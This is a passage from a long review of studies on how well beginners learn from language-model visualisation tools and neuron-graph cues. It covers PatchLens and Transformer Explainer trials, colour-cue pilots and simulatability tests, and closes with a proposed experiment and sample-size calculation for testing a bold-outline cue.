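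| Guided examples first | Learners start with prompts that the researchers have checked, and can ask for increasingly specific hints | The reader tries "everyone except" before typing a new phrase |
| Limits beside results | Each view explains what the technique can and cannot show | A note beside a path says that other words may also work |

Readable words solved only part of the problem, because people could read each cell in PatchLens without understanding the grid. In the later trial with 61 people, 38% of PatchLens users mentioned trouble understanding the display's rows, cells or values, compared with 24% of Transformer Explainer users. A neuron graph probably has the same weakness, since readers can understand the words "everyone" and "except" but may not know what the arrow and the bold outline mean.

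The third goal, to state the limits of a patch where learners see its result, was also hard to meet. Lincroft and colleagues say that PatchLens only partly meets it.

### A colour cue that failed

The first complete version of PatchLens marked the final predicted token with an orange fill. Ten philosophy students from a later course used that version for two hours, with a worksheet and a short introduction from an instructor. They commented that the orange fill and a control for skipping layers were hard to understand. Lincroft and colleagues removed the fill and added a tooltip to the control.

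The students had also overlooked the cell containing the final prediction, so the researchers gave it more emphasis. The orange fill apparently had not made the cell's meaning clear or drawn enough attention to it.

This is the closest evidence there is on N2G's bold outline. PatchLens's orange fill marks the output and N2G's outline marks the start of the path, so both use an arbitrary visual channel to show a node's role. The orange fill may also have confused readers because shading in the grid already shows probability, and they could have taken orange for an unusually high value. That is only a guess, since Lincroft and colleagues don't report what the students thought orange meant or how many complained about it.

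They also didn't try keeping the fill and adding a label such as "final prediction", so the pilot is better evidence about unexplained colours than about colour in general. The students' mean usability score of 51.9 was well below the usual benchmark of 68, but it covers the whole tool and doesn't isolate the harm done by the orange fill.

PatchLens still uses colour to show roles elsewhere. After a patch, the inserted cell is blue, cells that the patch could not reach are pink, and later cells that changed are purple. Purple presumably suggests a mixture of the two prompts, much as it does for query and key in Transformer Explainer. In the list that opens when a learner clicks a cell, orange marks the model's final answer. No study has checked whether beginners understand any of these colours without help.

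### What did 61 people learn?

In the final trial, 32 people used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer. Both groups then answered the same 13 multiple-choice questions about how chatbots produce text.

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| New or extended prompts run by the whole group | 211 | 27 |
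| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |
| Mentioned trouble operating the tool | 34% | 10% |

PatchLens users scored an average of 1.22 questions lower than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher. The gap is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, calculated from the published figures. Transformer Explainer may have taught noticeably more, or the two tools may have taught about the same amount. The trial could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.2 questions, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean the tools are equally good.

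The wording of one question favoured Transformer Explainer. The question was about what happens inside a model when a prompt includes three labelled examples, and the correct answer was that the model's "weights" do not change. That word appears in Transformer Explainer, but the PatchLens lessons teach the same idea without it. Leaving the question out reduces the gap to 0.91 out of 12. The Transformer Explainer group was also already more interested in AI, but adjusting for this and for a difference in exposure to AI media left the gap almost unchanged, at 1.28.

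### More experiments, but not higher scores

The large difference in prompts partly reflects how the tools work. PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, and its lessons suggest that learners try one of their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded, and users wrote 26 of their 27 prompts by just adding words to that sentence.

PatchLens users often kept the form of a lesson's question and changed its content. One lesson shows that the model has no access to earlier conversations. Its prompt mentions a favourite colour that the user supposedly named before and leaves the model to fill it in. One participant changed the colour to a kind of pet, and also asked the model for their mother's name. Others adapted the landmarks lesson to ask about capital cities. Beginners seem willing to experiment once they have seen an example of a useful experiment.

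This extra activity did not produce higher scores. The 13 questions may not have covered some of what people discovered, but the result suggests that the number of clicks or prompts is not a reliable measure of understanding. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that most links between how much people interacted with a lesson and how much they improved were weak or not statistically significant.

PatchLens did feel less demanding. Lincroft and colleagues measured this difference with Cliff's delta:

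*δ* = *P*(*x* > *y*) − *P*(*x* < *y*)

where *x* is the rating of a randomly chosen PatchLens user and *y* that of a randomly chosen Transformer Explainer user. The value was −0.38, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to −0.12, so the PatchLens user was more likely to give the lower rating. Still, a median of 7 out of 10 is hardly effortless.

The comments suggest that people struggled with technical terms in Transformer Explainer and with the controls in PatchLens. One PatchLens user spent a long time dragging and dropping without being sure it had worked. The percentages are approximate because the two researchers who categorised the comments often disagreed at first and settled their differences by discussion.

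*AnimatedLLM* (2026), which presents a tool that plays back recorded runs of language models, classes Transformer Explainer among tools for researchers or more knowledgeable audiences. It says that blog posts and videos help lay users instead. The complaints about jargon give some support to the first claim. The second is harder to accept, because Cho and colleagues' participants learned less from a blog post and a video than from Transformer Explainer.

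### Why did scores fall in Zhao's study?

Zhao and colleagues recruited adults in the United States through Prolific and analysed results from 605 of them. They assigned each person to one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity or the assumptions built into datasets. Participants used an interactive article, read a PDF of the same article without the interactive parts, or had no lesson. Each combination of topic and format had about 50 people.

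The language-model article lets people hide a word in a sentence, see which words a model suggests for the gap, and then change the rest of the sentence to see how the suggestions change. Afterwards, average scores on the language-model questions were 0.66 out of 1 with the interactive article, 0.68 with the PDF and 0.63 with no lesson. All three groups had scored higher beforehand, although the drop in the no-lesson group was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11).

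Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the problem may be how the lesson represents the model. Neither explanation accounts for the fall among people who had no lesson.

A simpler explanation is that the second test was harder. The paper's appendix shows that people answered different questions before and after the lesson. The first set was about a model that summarises scientific papers, and the second was about a lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a legal brief. In both sets, people had to identify problems and choose sensible ways to use the model, but no question covered how a model fills a gap in a sentence, which the interactive part of the lesson demonstrated.

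The fairness results suggest that the question sets did differ in difficulty:

| Fairness lesson | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive article | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| PDF | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| No lesson | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The group that had no lesson gained the most. They are unlikely to have learned that much about fairness by answering a questionnaire, so the second set of fairness questions was probably easier. If so, part of the gain in the other two groups also came from the easier questions.

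The researchers could probably check this with data they already have. People assigned to other topics answered one of the two language-model sets after their own lessons. Comparing their scores would give a reasonable idea of which set was harder.

Comparing the groups with one another is safer than comparing scores before and after. Zhao and colleagues did this across all four topics with the model

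*after* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *before* + *β*₂ × *PDF* + *β*₃ × *no lesson* + *error*

where *PDF* is 1 for people who read the PDF and 0 for everyone else, and *no lesson* works the same way. The interactive group is the baseline. For two people with the same earlier score, the model predicts that the one who read the PDF will score 0.01 lower than the one who used the interactive article (*p* = 0.64). The predicted disadvantage of having no lesson is 0.04 (*p* = 0.13).

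Neither difference is statistically significant, so this comparison does not support the paper's claim that interactive lessons "effectively enhance AI literacy". On questions about topics they had not studied, interactive learners did better than people who had no lesson, but not significantly better than PDF readers.

### Why the three studies differ

| | Cho and colleagues | Lincroft and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues, language-model topic |
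|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A model's parts and how it chooses a token | How a prediction changes from layer to layer | How a model fills a gap in a sentence |
| Comparison | Blog post or video | Another interactive tool | PDF of the same article, or no lesson |
| Guidance | 20 cards linked to the diagram | Nine lessons with 18 checked prompts and optional hints | The text of the article |
| Test | Seven questions on topics that all the resources covered | 13 questions on how chatbots produce text | Questions about using chatbots in science and law |
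| Result | Better than both alternatives | Inconclusive | No clear advantage |

The choice of comparison probably matters most. Transformer Explainer let people experiment, but it also differed from the blog post and the video in its wording, pictures, order and guidance, and any of these differences could have helped. Zhao and colleagues tested hands-on learning most directly. They compared an article with and without its interactive features and found almost no difference.

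However, their test was probably not sensitive enough to settle the question. Each person answered only two questions on their own topic at each stage, and the language-model questions had little to do with what people had tried in the article. People may also have had less practice, because they only had to spend five minutes with the interactive article. Transformer Explainer's quiz was closer to what people had studied, so it was more likely to show a benefit.

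The tools also can't be ranked fairly by their raw scores. Transformer Explainer users scored 73.3% on Cho and colleagues' quiz and 67% on Lincroft and colleagues', but the two quizzes had different questions and participants.

Guidance may explain the better results with Transformer Explainer, since people rated the guidance so highly. Lincroft and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues' study as evidence that unguided exploration works badly for language models, but that study didn't compare guided and unguided versions, and the fall in scores probably had another cause. The comments from beginners who didn't know where to look or what to try are stronger evidence for guidance.

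### An experiment for a neuron graph

A neuron graph suits this kind of guided experiment because readers can test the prediction each path represents. A reader could type a phrase, and the software could then run the model, show the neuron's activation on each word and highlight any matching path.

For the "except" neuron, the first two examples could be "everyone except", which makes the neuron fire, and "except" alone, which does not. Readers would see why the path starts at "everyone" before they need to remember what a bold outline means. The next instruction could be "Replace 'everyone' with another word. Does the neuron still fire?" PatchLens users readily reused questions of this kind, so readers might test other neurons this way.

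The software also needs to explain results that look like faults. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a researcher learns something from a patch that changes nothing, but a beginner may think the tool is broken. A beginner could misread a blank response to "except" in a neuron graph in the same way. A message such as "The neuron did not fire. Its activation was 0.2, and it needs at least 1.25" would show that the test had worked.

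The reader might also type "anybody except" and find that the neuron fires, although "anybody" is not in the graph. On Foote and colleagues' test passages, N2G missed about 18% of firings in layer 1, so readers should make discoveries like this fairly often. The software could display "You found a word that this graph missed" and add the word as a new node with a bold outline.

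## How can one test whether a visual cue is understood?

The surest way is to ask people questions they can answer only by using the cue, and to compare their answers with those of people who didn't have it. Many studies instead ask whether people liked a display, trusted the system behind it or felt confident. Those questions are easier to write, but a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

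| Measure | Typical question | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | "Was the bold outline helpful?" | The reader enjoys a graph they are misreading |
| Trust | "Do you trust this graph?" | The graph is often wrong |
| Confidence | "How sure are you that you can find the start of a path?" | The reader is sure of the wrong node |
| Correct answers | "Does the neuron fire on 'everyone except'?" | A lucky guess, or a wrong rule that happens to work |

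### A chart that people liked and trusted

Karny and colleagues used all four kinds of measure in their study of the circular personality chart. Their 80 participants spent about half an hour designing a chatbot for emotional support. Each wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape how a chatbot behaves. Before chatting, 42 saw the chart and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

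The chart covers eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic, or honest and sycophantic (inclined to flatter). Its inner ring is green for positive traits, red for negative and grey for neutral, and the wedges around it show the scores.

The scores come from the model's activations on the prompt, before the chatbot has written anything. To find a direction for empathy, the researchers took the average activations for empathetic answers and subtracted the average for unempathetic ones. The score for a new prompt is

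*s* = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

where *b* is that direction and *a* is the list of activations at the prompt's last token. The software then rescales the scores so that 1 is the highest value the researchers got from prompts written to push the trait as far as possible.

All participants predicted their chatbot's traits before the chart appeared. The researchers compared these predictions with the scores using paired *t*-tests and found significant differences for 11 of 15 traits. They left out the sixteenth, "toxic", because no prompt activated it. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. Two of the 11 differences (*p* = .011 and .040) would not be significant after a standard correction for running 15 tests, but the other nine would.

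It is less clear that people misjudged their chatbots. Their predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 traits, so they had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait. They got the level wrong, but the two scales may not match. An empathy rating of 9 out of 10 was presumably converted to 0.8, but a prompt needed to be close to the researchers' most extreme examples to score 0.8. Karny and colleagues accept that the conversion may have exaggerated people's predictions. The scores are also imperfect. In a check on artificial prompts, the intended strength of a trait explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five of the trait pairs, but only 34% for hallucination.

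The rest of the comparison used independent-samples *t*-tests:

| Outcome | Without the chart | With the chart | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot, 1 to 7 | 5.13 | 5.60 | .042 |
| Got the personality they wanted, 1 to 7 | 5.97 | 6.21 | .315 |
| Different prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 | .783 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 | .452 |

People who saw the chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to use it again. But they revised their prompts no more than the other group did, their chatbots ended up with similar traits, and they were no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour.

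The abstract of the 2026 conference version by Karny and colleagues still states that the interface "significantly increased user trust". This is a generous reading, because the chart group already trusted their chatbots slightly more at the start, though not significantly, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = .437). If the chart did raise trust, that isn't obviously good, since the chatbots were much the same.

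The lack of change in revisions is weak evidence too. With groups of this size, the tests had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. The task may also have given people little reason to revise, because most sensible prompts for a supportive chatbot produce something acceptable.

The study's larger gap is that no participant had to use the chart to answer a question. The researchers collected trait predictions only before showing the chart, and afterwards asked people how well they thought they could predict. One participant clearly read the chart, noticing that honesty scored low although the prompt had asked for it, but there is no way to tell whether the other 41 did.

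### Confidence can rise without accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured confidence and accuracy on the same questions. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict how it would answer a related question. For example, the first question might be whether all birds fly and the second whether some do. Participants then read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again.

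Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 questions in each round, that is 14 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Some people switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

Users' ratings are also an unreliable test of understanding. In Hase and Bansal (2020), *Evaluating Explainable AI*, 32 undergraduates predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews or estimated people's incomes. The students rated an explanation that combined four other kinds among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. Lincroft and colleagues also found that people who used PatchLens rated their understanding slightly higher than the Transformer Explainer group did, but scored lower.

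In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would label line charts, using highlights meant to mark the part of each chart that decided the label. The highlights overlapped with the right part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants' self-ratings matched their accuracy only in the group with perfect highlights. This result was exploratory, but it suggests that self-ratings may be unreliable for neuron graphs, which are rarely perfect.

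Correct predictions do not fully prove understanding. When Baer and colleagues asked people what the AI was using, some of those who had accurately predicted the labels described the wrong pattern. A test of a visual cue should therefore also ask people what they think the cue means.

### Tests that ask for a prediction

The idea behind a prediction test is that someone who understands an explanation should be able to foresee what the model does with a new input. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, call this person a "meta-predictor", because they predict a predictor. Their paper is sometimes treated as the origin of the method, but it builds on earlier work. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had described two versions in 2017:

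- In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. For a neuron graph, the question might be "Does the neuron fire on 'nobody except'?"
- In counterfactual simulation, a person also sees the original output and predicts what happens after a change. The question might be "The neuron fires on 'everyone except'. Does it still fire if 'guests' replaces 'everyone'?"

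Colin and colleagues tested heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. In each of three short rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images, this time with no heatmaps. The researchers scored each type of heatmap as

*utility* = *share correct after training with heatmaps* / *share correct after training without them*

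so a score above 1 means that the heatmaps helped. One of their classifiers told huskies from wolves by looking at the background instead of the animal. By the last round, people who had trained with the best heatmaps predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had trained without any, a utility of 1.34. Heatmaps also helped with leaves from two plant families, where the best score was 1.13. None helped with two similar kinds of fox. The researchers suspect that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for, which is also a fair description of an unexplained outline.

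A control group in the study saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier. On the husky task, this group did slightly worse than people with no heatmaps (0.95), so the real heatmaps had not worked simply by making people pay more attention.

Researchers have run similar tests on single units inside image models, which is closer to a neuron graph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people pictures that strongly activate a unit and asked which of two new images would also activate it. With computer-generated pictures, people were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and ordinary photographs worked even better. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people which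 of two patches, when covered, would change a unit's activation more. They found no evidence that the generated pictures helped people more than simpler alternatives.

The method is still in use. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), people studied five images marked with a unit's activation, then marked where they expected low, medium or high activation on new images. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the counterfactual version to compare two kinds of written explanation.

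Many researchers now save time by asking a language model to make the predictions instead of a person. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanation they are supposed to test. They can also be poor substitutes for people. On the questions people answered for Hong and Roth, a language model's yes-or-no prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time. A model that reads the graph as text is even less suitable for testing a visual cue such as an outline, because it never sees the cue.

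### A test of the bold outline

No published study seems to have tested whether readers understand border cues in neuron graphs. Foote and colleagues did not test any readers, and Gopal measured only whether people notice a thick border, not what they think it means.

A suitable experiment would show people a neuron graph and ask whether the neuron fires on various phrases. The graphs need a node with an arrow leading into it, because elsewhere the outline only repeats what the arrows show. Two drawings that differ only in the outline of such a node can test whether readers use it:

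```
Version A:   [green] ──> table ──> seven

Version B:   [green] ──> [table] ──> seven

[ ] = bold outline;  "seven" is red, the other words are blue
```

| Phrase | Version A | Version B | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "table seven" | Does not fire | Fires | The reader missed or misread the outline on "table" |
| "green table seven" | Fires | Fires | The reader can't follow a path |
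| "green seven" | Does not fire | Does not fire | The reader thinks words without a bold outline are optional |
| "green table" | Does not fire | Does not fire | The reader thinks the neuron fires on blue words |

In version A, "table seven" begins at a node that is not a valid start. A reader who ignores the outline will give the same answer for both versions and be right exactly half the time. "Green seven" reveals a subtler mistake. A reader who thinks a bold outline means "important" could answer "table seven" correctly in both versions but might also expect the neuron to fire without the plain "table".

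The words are deliberately unrelated because, with "all but one", people could answer from their knowledge of English without looking at the graph. Baer and colleagues chose line charts over photographs for a similar reason. The neurons also have to be invented, since the two versions can't both be true of the same real neuron.

Each participant would see one of four designs:

| Design | What the reader sees | What it adds |
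|---|---|---|
| No cue | All outlines are plain | A baseline |
| Border alone | Bold outlines with no explanation | Shows whether people guess the meaning |
| Border and legend | The same, with "A phrase that this neuron responds to can start here" | Shows whether one sentence is enough |
| Border and label | The same borders, with the word "start" on each bold node and no legend | Shows whether a word on the node works better than a legend |

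All four groups need the same introduction to arrows, red words and blue words, or the legend group will have an unfair advantage. Participants should not find out whether their answers were right until the end. Baer and colleagues gave feedback on 20 practice questions, which suited their purposes, but here feedback would let the border-alone group work out the border's meaning by trial and error.

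Showing each person all four designs would require fewer participants, but someone who had read the legend would remember it when they later saw the border alone. Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier study for a similar problem, because its participants always saw the examples first without explanations and then with them.

At the end, everyone except the no-cue group should write down what they think the outline means. Asking how confident people are in each answer is also useful. If the border-alone group is confident and wrong, the outline is worse than no cue, because those readers have no reason to look for a legend.

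### How many people would it take?

Suppose 60% of answers are correct without the cue and 75% with it, and each person answers one question. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares of correct answers. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. This gives

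*n* = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 149

or about 600 people for four groups. If the researchers plan three comparisons and correct for having three chances to find something, the number rises to about 199 per group. Smaller effects are much more expensive. Detecting a rise from 60% to 67.5%, half as large, would take about 640 people per group.

Asking each person several questions reduces these numbers, but by less than one might expect. Twelve answers from one person are not worth as much as 12 answers from different people, because someone who has understood the outline will get most of them right. If *m* is the number of questions and *ρ* measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (all right or all wrong), then

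*people per group* = 149 × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] / *m*

A reasonable guess for *ρ* is 1/3. This is its value if half the readers with a cue understand it completely and the other half answer at random, which makes their average score 75%.

| Questions per person | People per group if *ρ* = 0.1 | People per group if *ρ* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 149 |
| 4 | 48 | 75 |
| 12 | 26 | 58 |
| 24 | 21 | 54 |

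Twelve questions seems like a good choice. Going from 12 to 24 reduces the number of people needed per group by only four at the higher value of *ρ*, and doubles the length of each session. Tiredness is a concern with this kind of task. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, participants spent an average of 25 minutes on only two units.

With 58 people in each of four groups, the experiment needs 232 participants. Lincroft and colleagues paid $12 an hour. At that rate, 232 ten-minute sessions would cost $464 plus the recruitment site's fees, so the experiment is affordable.

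The analysis has to respect the fact that the answers come in groups. Treating 58 people's 696 answers as if 696 people had given them would make chance differences look significant. Questions vary as well, and one odd graph could produce an effect that no other graph shows. Lincroft and colleagues handled both problems with a model of the form

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *condition* + *person* + *question*

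where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, and *person* and *question* allow for better readers and harder items.

An average score of 75% with a legend could mean that everyone understood the outline a little, or that half understood it perfectly and half not at all. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, less accurate highlights mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than lowering everyone's score a little. A chart with one dot per participant would show this pattern. Individual scores should be read cautiously, though, because the typical measurement error for one person was about 1.5 questions on the 13-question test that Lincroft and colleagues used. Such tests are much better for comparing groups than for deciding whether a particular person has understood.

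### Questions that are too easy, and answers that don't last

A cue can't improve answers that are already right. In Hong and Roth's study, participants answered one set of questions correctly 82% of the time before they saw any explanation and 84% afterwards. Such a ceiling may also be why Eidt and Feldhus found no significant link between ELIA users' experience with language models and their comprehension scores.

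Easy questions also increase the number of participants needed. In the outline experiment, suppose a quarter of the questions are easy ones such as "green table seven", which 90% of people get right with or without the cue. The rest are like "table seven", where the cue raises accuracy from 50% to 70%. Overall accuracy then rises from 60% to 75%, as assumed above. If the researchers score only the harder questions, they need about 90 single answers per group to detect the effect instead of 149. The easy ones are still worth including to check that people are paying attention and can follow an arrow.

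The correct answers should be evenly split between "fires" and "does not fire". Neurons are silent on most tokens, and Foote and colleagues point out that always predicting silence gives a near-perfect score on the tokens where a neuron doesn't fire. A participant who always answered "does not fire" would also score well if the neuron didn't fire on most of the test phrases.

A short pilot with about ten people would show whether the questions are at the right level. If the no-cue group scores well above 50% on the "table seven" questions, something other than the outline is revealing the answer.

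Another issue is how long the understanding lasts. Colin et al. and Baer et al. both tested people straight after training. That is enough for a printed figure, because the legend is always beside the graph. People who return to an online tool may not open the legend again, so it would be worth inviting participants back a week later to read new graphs without it. The "start" labels would stay because they are part of the drawing, and their advantage might be greatest in this delayed test.

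Some people won't come back. If 30% drop out, the study must start with about 83 people to get 58 complete results. If more people drop out of one group than another, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because those who return may be the ones who found the graphs easy.

### Reading the graph correctly when the graph is wrong

A person can read a neuron graph correctly and still be wrong about the neuron. The experiment above avoids this problem by using invented neurons, for which the correct answer is whatever the graph implies. With real neurons, researchers have to decide whether to mark answers against the graph or against the neuron's actual activation.

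Suppose people read the graph correctly with probability *r*, and the graph is right about the neuron with probability *g*. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that a person's yes-or-no answer matches the neuron is

*r* × *g* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)

The second part covers cases where a misreading cancels out a mistake in the graph. If the graph is right 70% of the time, raising reading accuracy from 60% to 75% raises the accuracy of predictions about the neuron only from 54% to 60%. Detecting that rise would take about 1,065 single answers per group, seven times as many as before. A good cue could therefore easily look useless in a study that marked answers against the neuron.

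When *g* is below 0.5, reading the graph more accurately makes people's predictions worse. This could realistically happen in later layers, where most of the firings that N2G predicts are false alarms. People who follow the graph faithfully will then usually be wrong about the phrases where it predicts a firing.

To find out whether the outline works, researchers should count an answer as correct if it matches the graph, and report separately how often the graph is right. They should also ask "According to this graph, does the neuron fire?" rather than "Does the neuron fire?", because sceptical participants may answer the second question with their own judgement instead of what the graph shows.

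A final question could check whether people know how far to trust a graph they can read. It would show them a graph with the caption "When this graph predicts a response, it is right about 4 times in 10", and ask how many of ten predicted responses they expect to be real. Anyone who answers "ten" can read the graph but trusts it too much.
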